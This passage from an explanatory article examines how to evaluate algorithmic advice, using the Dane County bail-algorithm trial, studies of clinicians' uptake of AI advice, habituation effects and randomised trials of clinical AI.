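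The trial still gives only bounds for the algorithm alone, because the algorithm doesn't make the decisions in either half. In the half without advice, there were 210 people from whom only the algorithm would have demanded bail. Of these, 190 behaved well, so the algorithm made 170 more errors than the judge on these cases. The 100 people whom only the algorithm would have released could raise or lower that figure by up to 100, which gives a range of 70 to 270 more errors.

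The other half of the trial narrows this range. There, 465 of the people whom the algorithm would release did get a signature bond and behaved well. The first half must also contain at least 465 people whom the algorithm would release and who would behave well if released, but the judge released only 430 of them. So at least 35 of the 100 unknown people would have behaved well, and the range shrinks to between 70 and 200 more errors. The second half helps because the advice led the judge to release some different people. If the judge had ignored the advice completely, the range would not have narrowed.

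### What happened in Dane County

The Dane County algorithm based its risk scores on nine facts about a person's criminal history, plus age. The published data cover 1,891 first arrests, including the 943 cases without advice described earlier:

| Judge | Algorithm | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
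| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge disagreed with the algorithm about a fifth less often. Some decisions shifted towards cash bail and others away from it, and these shifts nearly cancelled, so the share of cases with cash bail rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%.

The advice did not detectably change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise. They also found no sign that the judge was good at spotting when to override the algorithm, either in cases where it recommended cash bail or in cases where it didn't.

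The algorithm's tendency to recommend needless cash bail was especially strong for non-white people. Whether that tendency makes it worse than the judge overall depends on w, the weight given to needless bail relative to a wrong release. For new violent crimes, the judge was clearly better when w was at least 0.35. For missed court dates, w had to be at least 1.63. That second threshold is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which reports that the algorithm had a significantly higher error rate for missed court dates with the two errors weighted equally, so the result for violent crime is more reliable. The algorithm alone wasn't clearly better than the judge at any weight from 0.01 to 100.

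The same study also tested a language model, Llama 3, which received the inputs to the risk score and had to answer 0 or 1. It too was harsher than the judge. It had no other information from the courtroom, so the test doesn't show how well a language model could do with a full record.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for cases where the advice would help. The best rule they found was to show the judge the advice only when the scores for missed court dates and new crimes were fairly high and the system had flagged a risk of violence. This lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the advice. They present all of these results as an illustration of their method, because the data were interim and covered about 40% of the cases in the trial.

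A more basic limit is that the framework scores every decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond. Suppose 100 people would miss court on a signature bond, and 60 of them would miss it even with money at stake. Cash bail counts as correct for all 100, although it gets only 40 of them to court. To separate these groups, an analyst would need to know how each person would behave under both decisions, which requires stronger assumptions. The measure also leaves out whether the person could pay, how a stay in jail affected their job or family, and other conditions a judge can set, such as drug testing.

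In medicine, the same measure would count giving a drug as correct for every patient who would die without it, including those the drug couldn't save, so a hospital should compare deaths directly.

### Advice changes people in ways a silent log cannot predict

Knowing exactly how well doctors and an AI each perform alone isn't enough to work out how the doctors would perform with the AI's advice. In the invented hospital, 38 of the 160 patients on whom they disagreed died with the doctors' treatment, and 50 would have died with the AI's. These two groups might not overlap at all. In that case, mortality would fall from 10.0% to 6.2% if the doctors followed the AI only for the 38, and rise to 15.0% if they followed it only for the 50. The result depends on which advice the doctors follow, and shadow mode can't show that because they never see the advice.

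People differ widely in how readily they take advice. Cardoso and Curigliano describe a study in which doctors planned breast cancer treatment before and after seeing a MammaPrint result. The first plan conflicted with the result for 368 patients, and the doctors changed the plan for 279 of them (76%). *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) found that clinicians who diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's answer accepted it in 79% of disagreements. The Dane County judge made a net move towards the advice in only about a fifth of disagreements.

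In the ear study, the advice mostly helped, correcting 384 errors in 1,300 assessments. But 46 correct diagnoses became wrong, and in 33 of those the AI had agreed with the clinician's first answer. Advice can therefore change the diagnosis even in cases that shadow mode would record as agreement. The professors rejected the AI's answer more often than junior doctors did, yet when they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 42% of the time. The study used stored images with known answers, which makes it much easier to learn whom to trust than on a ward, where nobody sees what the other treatment would have done.

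Combining humans with algorithms has a mixed record across many tasks. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 studies that measured the human alone, the algorithm alone and the human with the algorithm. The combination did best in only 16. A later meta-analysis found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, since a combination can fall short of an excellent AI and still improve on the unaided human. However, a good silent-trial result does not guarantee even an improvement on the unaided human.

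Trials of advice also need many patients, because people ignore much of the advice. Suppose doctors at the invented hospital followed the AI in a quarter of disagreements, regardless of which patients would benefit. Mortality would rise from 10.0% to 10.3%, and the hospital would need about 320,000 patients to detect the increase. If it instead randomised whether the AI's or the doctor's decision was followed in each disagreement, it could detect the AI's faults with 1,110 patients.

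### Repeated exposure

A doctor's response to the first recommendation may also differ from the response to the five-hundredth. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the effect of advice into parts:

effect after long use = effect on first use + habituation

Habituation is the change that comes from having received the advice before. If advice saves 10 lives per thousand when doctors first see it, and they later save 8 fewer because they have stopped checking or reading it, the lasting benefit is 2 lives per thousand. Habituation can also help, if doctors do badly at first and then learn when the AI is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which is the difference between how someone used to the advice performs once it is gone and how someone who never had it performs. A negative skilling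 effect would mean people had lost some of their own ability.

Habituation can bias a trial that randomises case by case, as the Dane County trial did. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and constant exposure would eventually make people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. In a trial that shows advice in half of the cases, people get half the exposure and become only 10 points more likely to follow it. Each switch to the algorithm's answer gains a correct decision 80% of the time and loses one 20% of the time, for an average net gain of 0.6 correct decisions. A long trial would therefore understate the improvement in accuracy by 10 × 0.6 = 6 points. If people instead grew tired of the algorithm's mistakes and followed it less, the trial would overstate the benefit of permanent use.

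Advice may also affect decisions in the cases without it, because the same person decides both. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no evidence that advice in one case affected decisions in later ones, but the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision makers rather than cases. Some always get advice, some never do, some start at staggered times and others stop at staggered times. Comparing new users with long-standing ones measures habituation, and comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it measures skilling. But in their simulations of growing over-reliance, where exposure added 10 points to the chance of following the algorithm, this design estimated the overall effect more accurately only with more than about 830 decision makers. The median trial in their review had 89. Most hospitals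 could more realistically give some doctors advice throughout and others none, though this simpler design can't separate first impressions from habits.

Few trials of algorithmic advice have examined how its effect changes with repeated exposure. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials in which at least some people received advice more than once, and only 51 examined this. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases. An AI tool did most of the screening for the review and one person checked the results, so the counts may be slightly off.

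### From a silent phase to a randomised trial

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) describes silent testing as a useful step between tests on old records and unrestricted use. Many products never reach a trial that measures their effect on patients. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) reports that prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The same review raises an ethical problem with the silent half of a trial, where the software may flag a patient as being in danger while nobody on the ward sees the warning. Designers can have the system alert staff whenever the risk exceeds a set level, regardless of assignment, but as with other exclusions, the trial then provides less evidence about those patients.

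VITAL-MD, a Korean trial of DeepCARS, is a current example of going from observation to randomisation. DeepCARS predicts cardiac arrest in patients on general wards. According to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (2026), earlier observational studies had found it predicted better than conventional warning scores. Four hospitals then switched from usual care to the AI at staggered times between April 2025 and March 2026. The researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027, so nobody yet knows whether better predictions led to fewer deaths. With only four hospitals, an unrelated change at one of them, such as a new emergency team, could noticeably affect the result.

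Trials of other systems give some idea of what to expect. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials and found that 74% leaned in the AI's favour. That is encouraging, but the count doesn't show how large the benefits were, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing trials. Among 14 trials of prediction and decision support, 10 leaned in the AI's favour. In the other four, the advice often came as an alert that interrupted clinicians and required a response. One of those systems found substantially more possible missing diagnoses than standard practice did, which would have looked excellent in a silent trial. But clinicians accepted few of its alerts, and the quality of care did not measurably improve.
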